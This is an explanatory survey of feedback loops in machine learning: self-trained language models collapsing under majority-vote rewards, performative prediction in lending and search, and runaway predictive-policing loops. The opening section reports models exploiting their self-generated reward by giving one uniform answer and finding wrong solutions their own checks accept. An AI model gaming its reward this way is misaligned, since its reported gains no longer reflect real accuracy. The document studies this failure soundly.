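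Matching directions at each step also did not lead to equally good models. In separate 20-step runs starting from the same Qwen model, accuracy on single MATH-500 solutions rose by 23.7 points when training on votes and 26.2 points when training on true answers. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 solutions rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Larger batches did not close the gap. One possible reason is that the errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

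### Where the two accounts meet

The accounts disagree about what training does when the majority answer to a problem is wrong. According to the sharpening theorem, it should make the model more certain of the wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a voted batch update would raise the chance of a correct solution on 82% of such problems. They also checked 66 hard test problems that the model had not trained on and whose majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13, about three times as many as sampling variation alone would produce.

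The theorem holds when a model trains on one problem, or when problems do not affect one another. In a large and varied batch, the outcome for each problem depends mostly on the other problems. Experiments by He and colleagues also provide evidence for this. They trained a model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. Afterwards, the model correctly solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

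The collapse fits the batch account better than the single-problem theorem, even though He and colleagues documented it and Wilson and colleagues did not. Once a model starts giving the same answer to several problems, the reward for doing so pushes the weights in the same direction for all of them. Because the problems share this error, larger batches do not remove it. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of only 16 problems, so unrelated errors would have had less chance to cancel. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to outweigh the rest at about 40 to 65 problems.

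This explanation remains a conjecture because Wilson and colleagues stopped training after 26 steps. Their batches were large, so the model had seen about 6,700 problems by then, roughly as many as Shafayat's model had seen when its accuracy peaked. They report that the randomness of the model's text rose sharply after step 15, which might have been the beginning of a collapse, but they did not analyse that stage.

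*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the error rate matters as little as the gradients suggest. The researchers replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong labels, and Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong. But Llama models, and a Qwen model working on graph puzzles, did worse when 50% or more were wrong. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones.

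In the same study, majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. A Llama model that had failed with voting improved with it after Rahman and colleagues trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. Training it on final answers without the reasoning did not help. Whichever account of the mechanism is right, voting seems to work only if the model can already reason soundly about many of the problems.

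### Ways to postpone the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, and tracked accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set and on three separate tests, so fewer than 200 labelled problems were enough to choose a good stopping point. The model's own reward could not have been used to choose it, because the reward was still rising.

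Small datasets are safer than large ones. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With few problems, the model soon gives the same answer to a problem every time. All the rewards are then equal, and training stops changing the weights. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, and learning to give one standard answer to every problem raises the reward on all of them. This probably explains why TTRL worked on a test of 30 problems. Even training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong improved the model's accuracy on other tests.

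Wilson and colleagues had expected errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems. The results with small datasets suggest that errors stop accumulating once the model's solutions agree. This makes small datasets useful for adapting a model to a particular set of questions, but limits how much the model can learn from them.

Training on easy problems has a similar effect. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's solutions agreed most, which can be selected without true answers. The model did not collapse during three passes through this subset, and it became nearly as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain by exploiting it. The researchers note that it could still collapse later.

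They also tried labelling every problem once with the original model and keeping those labels. The model then earns little by answering 1 to everything, because the labels no longer change with its answers. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, but fixed labels can slow learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model at step 20, the original model's labels were right for 33% of problems and fresh labels for 35%, yet the original labels produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh labels.

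### Checking the answer outside the model

None of these remedies identifies which answers are right. For some tasks, a program can do this by running code against tests, putting numbers into a proposed integral, or checking a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. He et al. point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems translated into formal statements. Checking a formal proof takes seconds, even though finding it may take years, and the result does not depend on how confident the model is.

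In the earlier example, the right answer started at 35% and a wrong one at 40%. Three full updates with voted labels reduced the right answer to 4%. With a checker that rewards only correct solutions, three full updates raised it to 59%, 80% and then 92%. The sharpening is equally strong in both cases, but with the checker it favors the right answer.

He and colleagues also had the model check its own answers to puzzles that ask how to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that its own checks accepted, and then recovered. The model's accuracy on the puzzles kept rising, to well above that of a model rewarded for low entropy. An instruction-trained version improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues group this method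 with external checks, but it is partly internal, because the model itself applies the rules of arithmetic. A less capable version worked with only one of two wordings of the request.

External checks also have limits. Tests can miss a bug, and a formal statement can differ from the intended question. A checker can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of batches of 16 solutions will contain a correct one. The other batches earn no reward and leave the weights unchanged, whereas a vote on the same solutions would reward the most common wrong answer.

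## Credit scores and other predictions that people respond to

A bank's credit scores affect what happens to loan applicants, whose records then become the bank's next training data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe two such effects in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. If a model predicts a high risk of default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could correct for this by predicting the risk separately for each interest rate. The second effect, which is harder to correct, is that applicants may change their finances to get a better score, for example by altering their payment patterns. The correlations that the model learned from earlier customers may then no longer hold.

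### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces a framework that covers both effects. Its central concept is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each model the data that the bank would collect after deploying it. These data include the applicants' features, such as income, and their outcomes. In the basic version, a model always produces the same data, whichever models the bank used before.

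*Repeated retraining* means fitting a model to the data produced under the last deployed model, deploying the new model, and repeating both steps. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of all the models the bank could deploy, when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

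A bank can check stability with its own data by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, it would also have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them even if a better model exists.

Suppose a bank predicts that a group of borrowers will default with probability θ, and the interest rate it then charges makes them default with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. Retraining replaces each prediction with the default rate that resulted from it. A first prediction of 0.2 becomes 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, and the predictions settle at 0.6. At that point 60% of the borrowers default, as predicted. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the average squared error of this prediction is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

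If the bank predicts 1 instead, 80% of the borrowers default. The prediction is wrong for the other 20%, so the loss is 0.20. This prediction is 20 points too high, but it has a lower loss because a group in which 80% default is easier to predict than one in which 60% do. In general the loss is 0.3 − 0.1θ, which falls as the prediction θ rises, so the performatively optimal model is the one that causes the most defaults.

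Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting the present data better, from *steering*, which means changing the data so that they are easier to fit. On the data from the stable model, a prediction of 1 would have a loss of 0.40, much worse than the stable model's 0.24. The borrowers' reaction to the prediction lowers its loss to 0.20, so the whole gain comes from steering. A bank has a reason not to steer borrowers toward default, because it loses money when they default, but a platform that predicts clicks and earns money from them has no such reason to avoid steering users toward clicking.

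Steering people lowers the loss much only if the predictor has enough power over them. Suppose the default probability is 0.57 + 0.05θ. Retraining still settles at 0.6, and the best prediction, 0.606, lowers the loss by only 0.00003. If the default probability is instead 0.12 + 0.8θ, retraining also settles at 0.6, but that prediction is close to the worst possible. Its loss is again 0.24, near the maximum of 0.25, while predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.12 and predicting 1 gives 0.08.

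### How far a search engine can move clicks

Researchers call the strength of such influence *performative power*. It is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by switching from its current algorithm to another in a given set. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured it for web search in *An engine not a camera*. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches. They made about 57,000 searches over five months.

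| Change to Google's results | Fall in clicks on the original first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Moved down, with ads or shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last figure is an average over searches for which Google normally shows ads or shopping boxes. The effect of position was larger for searches with many candidate results. It also seemed larger on Bing, but the participants made few searches there. Clicks therefore depended on where a result appeared as well as on what people wanted to find.

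Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose these changes with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The experiment mostly tested smaller changes, so the researchers treat its results as a lower limit on Google's power.

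These figures describe one round of influence and don't give the feedback strength b of a search engine that retrains on clicks. b also depends on how the engine turns clicks into rankings, and researchers have developed many ways to correct click data for position. An engine without such a correction would treat the 42% drop as evidence that the result was worse. The study also had few participants, and people who install a research extension may not be typical users.

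### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn the first into the second.
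- The *smoothness* s limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The slope is taken with respect to the model's parameters.
- The *curvature* c is the least amount by which that slope grows for each unit that the parameters move away from their best values.

If ε·s/c is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε·s/c.

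The proof compares two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Deploying them produces two datasets that are at most ε·d apart, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs between the datasets by at most s·ε·d. Refitting a model to each dataset gives two new models, a distance D apart. The second new model is the best fit to its own dataset, so its slope there is zero and its slope on the first dataset is at most s·ε·d. The same slope on the first dataset is also at least c·D, because the model is a distance D from the best fit to that dataset. D is therefore at most ε·s/c times d. This is the same kind of contraction that makes a table of Q-values settle.

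For squared error with a single prediction, s and c are equal, and the ratio is the size of the feedback strength b. In the first borrower example the ratio is 0.5, and the distance to the stable prediction halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

Without any one of the assumptions, retraining can fail to converge. The most surprising requirement is that the loss be curved. Suppose the prediction θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the loss is the outcome times θ, and the outcome is a positive number ε times the previous prediction. The loss is then a straight line in θ, so unless the previous prediction was 0, the best fit is at one end of the range. If the previous prediction was positive, the next is −1, and the one after that is 1. Retraining swings between these extremes forever, however small ε is, although 0 is a stable prediction. A loss that isn't smooth causes a similar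 problem, because its slope can change a lot after a small change in the data.

The theorem also limits the distance between the stable and optimal models. If moving one data point by one unit changes the loss by at most K, that distance is at most 2Kε/c. In the first borrower example, this limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. For the borrowers who barely react, the limit is 0.05 and the distance is 0.006. Retraining therefore finds a nearly optimal model when people respond weakly. Finding the exact optimum is harder because the loss after deployment can curve downwards even when retraining converges, as it does in the example with 0.8θ.

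### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. They used the records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, predicted who would default. The simulated applicants could adjust three of the features: the number of open credit lines, the share of available credit they used, and the number of real-estate loans.

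Each applicant shifted an adjustable feature by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. This is the best response for someone who wants a low score but must make an effort that grows with the square of the change. A larger ε means that features are easier to change. For example, if the number of open credit lines has a weight of 0.5, applicants change it by 0.005 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and by half a standard deviation at ε = 1. Their chance of repaying stayed the same, so any improvement in their scores came only from gaming the model. The simulator is part of the WhyNot software package. In the version used for these experiments, applicants start every round from their original features.

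Retraining converged when ε was small but not when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, the models converged close to the optimum for small ε and swung back and forth for large ε. Of the values tested in the full simulation, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The curvature c was about 0.054 and s was at least 2, so the theorem could guarantee convergence only for ε below 0.027, where applicants hardly react.

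The condition is stricter than necessary here. Perdomo and colleagues also tried updating the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it completely. None of their values of ε met the condition for that method, yet it also converged when ε was small. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) repeated the exercise with a different kind of model. It interprets a stable model as one that relies less on the features applicants can adjust, which suggests why such a model can cope with gaming.

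The simulation uses real records, but the applicants' reactions are made up. Every applicant shifts the same features by the same amount, so a given model still ranks them in the same order. Real applicants differ in how much they know about the model and how easily they can change their finances. Some changes, such as paying off debts, would also make them more likely to repay.

### Strong and abrupt responses

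A stable model may not exist if people respond abruptly, for example if drivers all avoid a road once its predicted delay exceeds ten minutes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal prediction is one half, with a loss of 0.25.

When institutions act on whether a prediction falls above or below a cutoff, they create a jump in outcomes at that cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. It cites a study of Wisconsin public schools as evidence that graduation rates jump there.

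A population can respond gradually to a change in a cutoff even when the cutoff affects each person abruptly. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a bank that lends to everyone with a score above a cutoff. Getting a loan abruptly changes an applicant's chance of default, but raising the cutoff slightly affects only the few applicants near it. The sensitivity is therefore the effect of a loan times the density of applicants around the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points, the sensitivity is 0.2. If scores are five times as dense near the cutoff, the sensitivity is 1.

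*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible outcomes that is meant to contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. Mahrous and Di Pietro asked whether a forecaster can guarantee this for the data that a stable model produces. They measure sensitivity by the largest change in the probability of any event, which is a different measure from ε. If the sensitivity can be 1 or more, the only method that works for every possible response is to give sets that contain all possible outcomes. Below 1, the amount of data needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², where L is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a forecaster needs about four times as much data as without feedback, and at 0.9 about a hundred times as much.

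If people respond strongly but gradually, a stable model exists provided that the loss is convex (never curves downwards) and the parameters have limits, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is *PPAD-complete* once ε·s/c is slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in games without special structure, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that.

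Finding the stable model stays hard even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The bank could find it by solving linear equations if the parameters had no limits, but when they do, it also has to work out which parameters are at their upper or lower bound. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The proof covers ratios that exceed 1 by a tiny amount when the answer must be very precise, but only those that exceed it by some fixed amount when a rough answer is enough. However, Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for ratios extremely close to 1. These are worst-case results, so retraining may still succeed in a particular case, as it did for some of the simulated lenders.

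A bank could try to avoid the problem with *regularisation*, the kind of penalty on large weights that also steadied Q-learning. The penalty increases the curvature c and can bring the ratio below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may also eliminate the meaningful stable models. For example, a large enough penalty pushes all the weights in a credit model close to zero. The model is then stable, but it is useless because it gives every applicant nearly the same score.

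### Choosing among models at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the bank choose at random among several models, just as the traffic service could toss a coin to choose between two forecasts. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In the example with the jump at one half, an even mixture of the predictions 0.49 and 0.51 has an average loss of 0.26. The best single prediction for the resulting outcomes is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, and the difference shrinks to zero as the two predictions approach one half.

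They proved that a bank can always find such a mixture with a *no-regret* algorithm. This is a training method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever the data are. If the bank deploys each model the algorithm produces and feeds the resulting data back to it, the no-regret property guarantees that no single model would have done much better on those data, which is what it means for the mixture to be stable. The rest of the proof shows that this still holds despite sampling error. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, and it also covers responses that depend on all earlier models.

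Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, has the no-regret property when the loss is convex. Retraining on all the data collected so far also has this property when the loss is squared error. In the example with the jump, a bank that starts at 0 and then always predicts the average of all past outcomes would predict 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4 in the next rounds and get ever closer to one half. If the bank retrained on only the latest data, its predictions would swing between 0 and 1. Keeping old data steadies this loop, much as it did for language models trained on generated text.

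Deploying a new model takes time, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. With a no-regret algorithm, the gap to perfect stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments for convex losses in general, and roughly 1/T for squared error. Leaving out constants, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 10,000 deployments even in the faster case. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced the number to about

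d · ln(1/gap),

where d is the number of parameters and the formula again leaves out constants and smaller factors. For a credit model with ten parameters and the same gap, that is about 92. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the gap has to be small compared with 1/d. Their method requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks, and a model with a million parameters would still need millions of deployments.

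If ε·s/c is at most 1, the bank can average the parameters of all the models in the mixture to get a single stable model, so it doesn't need to randomise. Averaging works for the slightly stronger kind of stable mixture that the newer method finds. It also works when the ratio is exactly 1, where the original theorem gives no guarantee.

Random mixtures have a drawback in lending, because two applicants with identical records could get different scores if the bank drew different models for them. Perdomo's earlier criticism of randomised forecasts, that they may explain none of the variation in outcomes, also applies. Like a single model, a stable mixture can also make its own predictions come true.

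### Recovering the ranking

For some purposes, a predictor only needs to rank cases correctly. Hardt proved that retraining can recover the ranking given by the outside signal even when feedback is strong enough to make the predictions diverge. He assumes that the average outcome is a·f* + b·f, as in the video example, with a positive weight a on the true quality f*.

One method is regularisation. If the platform adds δ times the squared prediction to the loss, each new prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ. The feedback strength falls from b to b/(1 + δ), and the loop settles at

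a·f*/(1 + δ − b)

whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. Take a = 0.1 and b = 1.1, which makes predictions grow without limit, and set δ to 0.5. A video worth 10 minutes then ends up with a prediction of 2.5 minutes, and one worth 6 minutes with 1.5. Both numbers are far too low, but the order is right.

Anagnostides and colleagues' warning about regularisation doesn't apply here, because in Hardt's model the penalty shrinks all predictions by the same factor. In their harder cases, limits on the parameters prevent this uniform shrinking.

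The other method is *normalisation*. After each round, the platform rescales all its predictions so that their squares add up to a fixed total. This stops the feedback from growing, while the outside signal keeps pulling the predictions in the same direction. Hardt measures the error by the angle between the lists of predictions and true qualities. Each round multiplies the tangent of half this angle by at most b/(a + b), with the true qualities rescaled in the same way. This factor is below 1 however large b is, but convergence is slow when b is much larger than a. The method fails only if the first predictions are exactly opposite to the true qualities.

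Suppose one video is worth 10 minutes and another is worth 6, but the platform starts with the two predictions swapped. If the feedback is twice as strong as the outside signal, the worse video still has the higher prediction after one round, and the better video overtakes it after two.

These results also apply to predicted probabilities, such as the chance of default, if the log-odds respond linearly. But to set interest rates, a bank needs the probabilities themselves, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

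The guarantee for the ranking also requires a and b to be the same for every item. The earlier pair of videos, worth 10 and 6 minutes with feedback strengths of 0.9 and 0.95, ended up in the wrong order. A penalty with δ = 0.5 also corrects that order. The predictions settle at about 1.7 and 1.1 minutes, because the penalty weakens both loops and the small difference in feedback then matters less. A penalty cannot correct for differences in a, because a platform that sees only the product a·f* cannot tell a good video from one whose quality has more influence on watch time.

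## Predictive policing and crimes found where police are sent

In the credit simulation, the bank learned how every applicant behaved, whatever its model had predicted. Police records are less complete. When a resident reports a stolen car, the police record the theft regardless of where they were patrolling. But they usually learn of drug possession only if an officer finds it. If *predictive policing* software, which forecasts where crime will occur, learns from such discoveries, it gets data only from the places it selected. This problem is called *selective observation*. The ten-minute video in the first section kept its two-minute prediction for the same reason, because the platform never showed the video to anyone.

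### From past incidents to patrol boxes

PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold one of the most widely used systems in the United States. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the algorithm as Los Angeles police tested it. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in each box n at time t as

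λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μₙ is high if the box had many incidents over the past 365 days. The sum runs over the box's past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by θω at first, and this increase decays at rate ω. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected crimes per day immediately afterwards and about 0.007 ten days later.

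Every morning at four, the software refitted these numbers and ranked the boxes. Officers got a map of the top 20 and spent their free patrol time there. The map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes were on it again the next day, and 62% were on it a month later.

The algorithm uses the time, place and type of an incident, but not how the police found out about it. If a patrol discovers an offence in a box and the department adds it to the data, the box's rate goes up and another patrol there becomes more likely.

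### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Most of these offences have no victim who would call the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look.

A synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics, combined with a 2011 national health survey, provided an estimate of actual drug use to compare with police records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, varying mostly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

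Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose boxes for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The patrols in this first test did not change the data, so the algorithm was only reproducing the pattern in the arrests, without feedback.

In a second test, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in targeted boxes by 20% and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted rate in targeted boxes, relative to the rate elsewhere, was higher than in the run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, and they had no measurement of how much more crime officers find when software sends them somewhere.

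The health survey also places drug users at their homes, which may not be where they commit the offence. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group also points out that the second test does not depend on the survey. Even if the data were representative at first, adding crimes discovered in targeted places would make them unrepresentative.

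### An urn with balls of two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two areas. In their model, an urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate, an assumption that favours the police.

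Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but past patrols have left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Area A then gets 60% of the visits and, on average, 60% of the new discoveries, so its expected share stays at 60% and the officer never learns that the crime rates are equal. This is the earlier loop with a = 0 and b = 1, in which new data reproduce any existing error. Chance moves the share up or down, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the initial numbers of balls. With 60 and 40, the final share is typically within about five percentage points of 60%, while with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

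If the crime rates differ, let x be A's share of the balls. The expected share of new balls that are red is

λ_A · x / (λ_A · x + λ_B · (1 − x)),

where λ_A and λ_B are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The odds of red among the new balls are therefore λ_A/λ_B times the odds in the urn. If A has more crime, new discoveries always favour A more than the existing record does. A's share rises to the correct value and keeps going, towards 100%. Even with rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up visiting only the area with 11%.

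In a larger example, a department makes 100 patrols a month. Patrols find a crime 30% of the time in area A and 20% of the time in area B, so A should get 60% of the patrols. The department starts with ten recorded incidents in each area, so in the first month it sends 50 patrols to each and records 15 new incidents in A and 10 in B. The table shows A's share of the patrols after that, ignoring random variation. The last column includes the correction explained below.

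| Months of data | All records kept | Only the last month kept | All records kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 62% | 77% | 59% |
| 6 | 66% | 92% | 59% |
| 12 | 71% | 99% | 60% |

A department that keeps only the last month's records reaches the correct answer after one month and then overshoots it, because the odds grow by half every month. One that keeps all its records overshoots much more slowly and would take more than 35 years to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 11%, one visit a day and ten old records per area, it would take about 800 years to reach two thirds. The theorem about the urn's long-run behavior is therefore little help in predicting what happens in a city within a decade. How far back the software's records go matters a great deal, and PredPol's went back at most a year.

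Ensign and colleagues simulated this limited memory by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents (609 and 379) and estimated that 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences actually happened there per day. Based on these estimates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days its share moved towards 100%.

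### Why reports weaken the runaway

Suppose residents of A also report 30 crimes a month and residents of B report 20, wherever the patrols go. These reports are an outside signal. If every patrol went to A, police would record 30 discoveries and 30 reports from A and 20 reports from B that month. A would account for 75% of the new records, so its share of the patrols would fall below 100%.

But it would not fall to 60%. At that share, A has 18 discoveries and 30 reports, B has 8 and 20, and A's share of the new records is 63%. The loop settles where the two shares agree, which requires

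x = (30x + 30)/(70 + 10x),

or about 64.6%. If residents reported three times as many crimes, it would settle at 61.6%. The error disappears only if discoveries count for nothing or the areas have equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues note that a department has little use for the software when crime rates are equal, since the point is to send patrols where there is more crime.

### Discounting expected discoveries

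If 90% of patrols go to area A, 90% of the discoveries should come from there even if both areas have the same amount of crime. The correction removes this effect by dividing each discovery by the probability that a patrol would be in that area. In the table's first month, 15 discoveries in A count as 15/0.5 = 30 and 10 in B count as 10/0.5 = 20. If A later gets 80% of the patrols, its 24 discoveries count as 24/0.8 = 30 and B's 4 count as 4/0.2 = 20. The patrol shares cancel, so each month adds records in the true proportion of 30 to 20, and A's share of patrols approaches 60%. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since the 1950s when some people were more likely to be sampled than others.

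Ensign and colleagues discard some incidents instead of weighting them. With two areas, A and B, they keep each incident that police discover in A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, which on average has the same effect as weighting. This filter changes only the input to the prediction software, so the software itself can stay the same. Reports from residents don't pass through the filter because they don't depend on patrols.

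They tried this on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data, running each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the correct shares, even when the data included reported crimes. With the filter, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares, though still noisily.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. In these simulations the officer chose an area at random in proportion to predicted crime, but the real system listed the top 20 boxes. A box that is never listed produces no discoveries, so there is nothing to reweight. If a box has a 1% chance of a patrol, a single discovery counts as 100, which makes the estimates erratic. The correction also assumes that officers look equally hard everywhere. If they stop more people in A than in B during visits of the same length, the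 corrected data will still overstate crime in A.

### The developers' reply

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol said it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Azavea, which developed the competing product HunchLab, said it relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. If that is right, the urn model without reports does not describe the systems these companies sold. Developers also objected that patrols are supposed to deter crime. A patrol that prevents a burglary removes an incident from the next training set, which makes the feedback negative.

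The main field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a human analyst each drew a map of 20 boxes to target burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days with the algorithm's map to days with the analyst's and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. The total number of arrests in each division was also about the same on both kinds of days.

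Inside the boxes, there were more arrests on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher there. The likeliest explanation is that the algorithm was better at finding places with crime. (Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result, since Brantingham and colleagues disclose that the two co-founded PredPol and were directors of it.)

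### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

The trial could detect an immediate effect, such as Black people making up a larger share of arrests on days when officers followed the algorithm's map. But it could have missed a moderate difference between groups, because officers made only 20 arrests of white people in the boxes on analyst days and 32 on algorithm days.

The trial could not detect a loop that builds up over years. It lasted only between 167 and 239 days per division, and days with the algorithm's map alternated at random with days with an analyst's map in the same division, all adding to the same crime records. If patrols on Monday distorted the records, the distortion would affect Tuesday's map whether the algorithm or the analyst drew it. The analysts in Los Angeles also relied on maps of recent crimes, so they were part of a similar loop. Comparing the two kinds of days cancels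 out any effect they share. To measure the loop, a department would have to use the software in some areas and not in others for a long time, and keep separate records for each area.

The choice of crimes also matters, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a system trained on crimes that police discover. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department used data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Their study and the Oakland simulation are compatible because they concern different input data.

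### When patrols change the record

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured the effect of patrols in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for daytime forecasts, which changed the map boxes officers were told to patrol. The software kept computing the old boxes, so Jabri could compare the boxes officers were told to patrol with similar ones they no longer saw.

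Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, an increase as large as their average level. The forecasts used both kinds of incident as inputs, so the feedback was negative for serious crime and positive for gunshot calls. The direction of the loop therefore depended on which crimes the department chose to include. Jabri had data on where officers were told to go but not on where they went, and did not follow the forecasts over several rounds.

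The study also found a racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial had not. In and around the patrolled boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, while arrests of Black people did not. The study found weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. However, the two studies made different comparisons, since officers in Los Angeles always had boxes to patrol, whereas Jabri estimated what happens when a place becomes a box.

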